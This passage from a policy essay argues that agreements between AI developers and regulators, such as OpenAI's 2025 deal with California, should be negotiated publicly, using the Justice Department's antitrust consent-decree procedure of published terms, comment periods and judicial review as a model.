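The public learned the terms of OpenAI's 2025 deal with California only after the parties had signed it. CalMatters reported that important questions about the safeguards meant to keep the nonprofit independent remained unanswered, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for details. The document setting out the safety committee's powers was still unpublished almost a year later. Drug makers also negotiate their agreements in private, but the inspector general works from a public template, so outsiders can see where the final terms depart from it.

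US antitrust law offers a better procedure. When the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case by consent, it must publish and explain the proposed terms, allow 60 days for public comments and respond to them. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. An AI agency could follow the same steps, with a shorter comment period if the danger were urgent, and publish every annex that did not reveal a security flaw. Bargaining in public would take longer and might make a developer less willing to make concessions. To limit the delay, the rules on monitoring and isolated test environments could take effect on the day the parties publish the draft.
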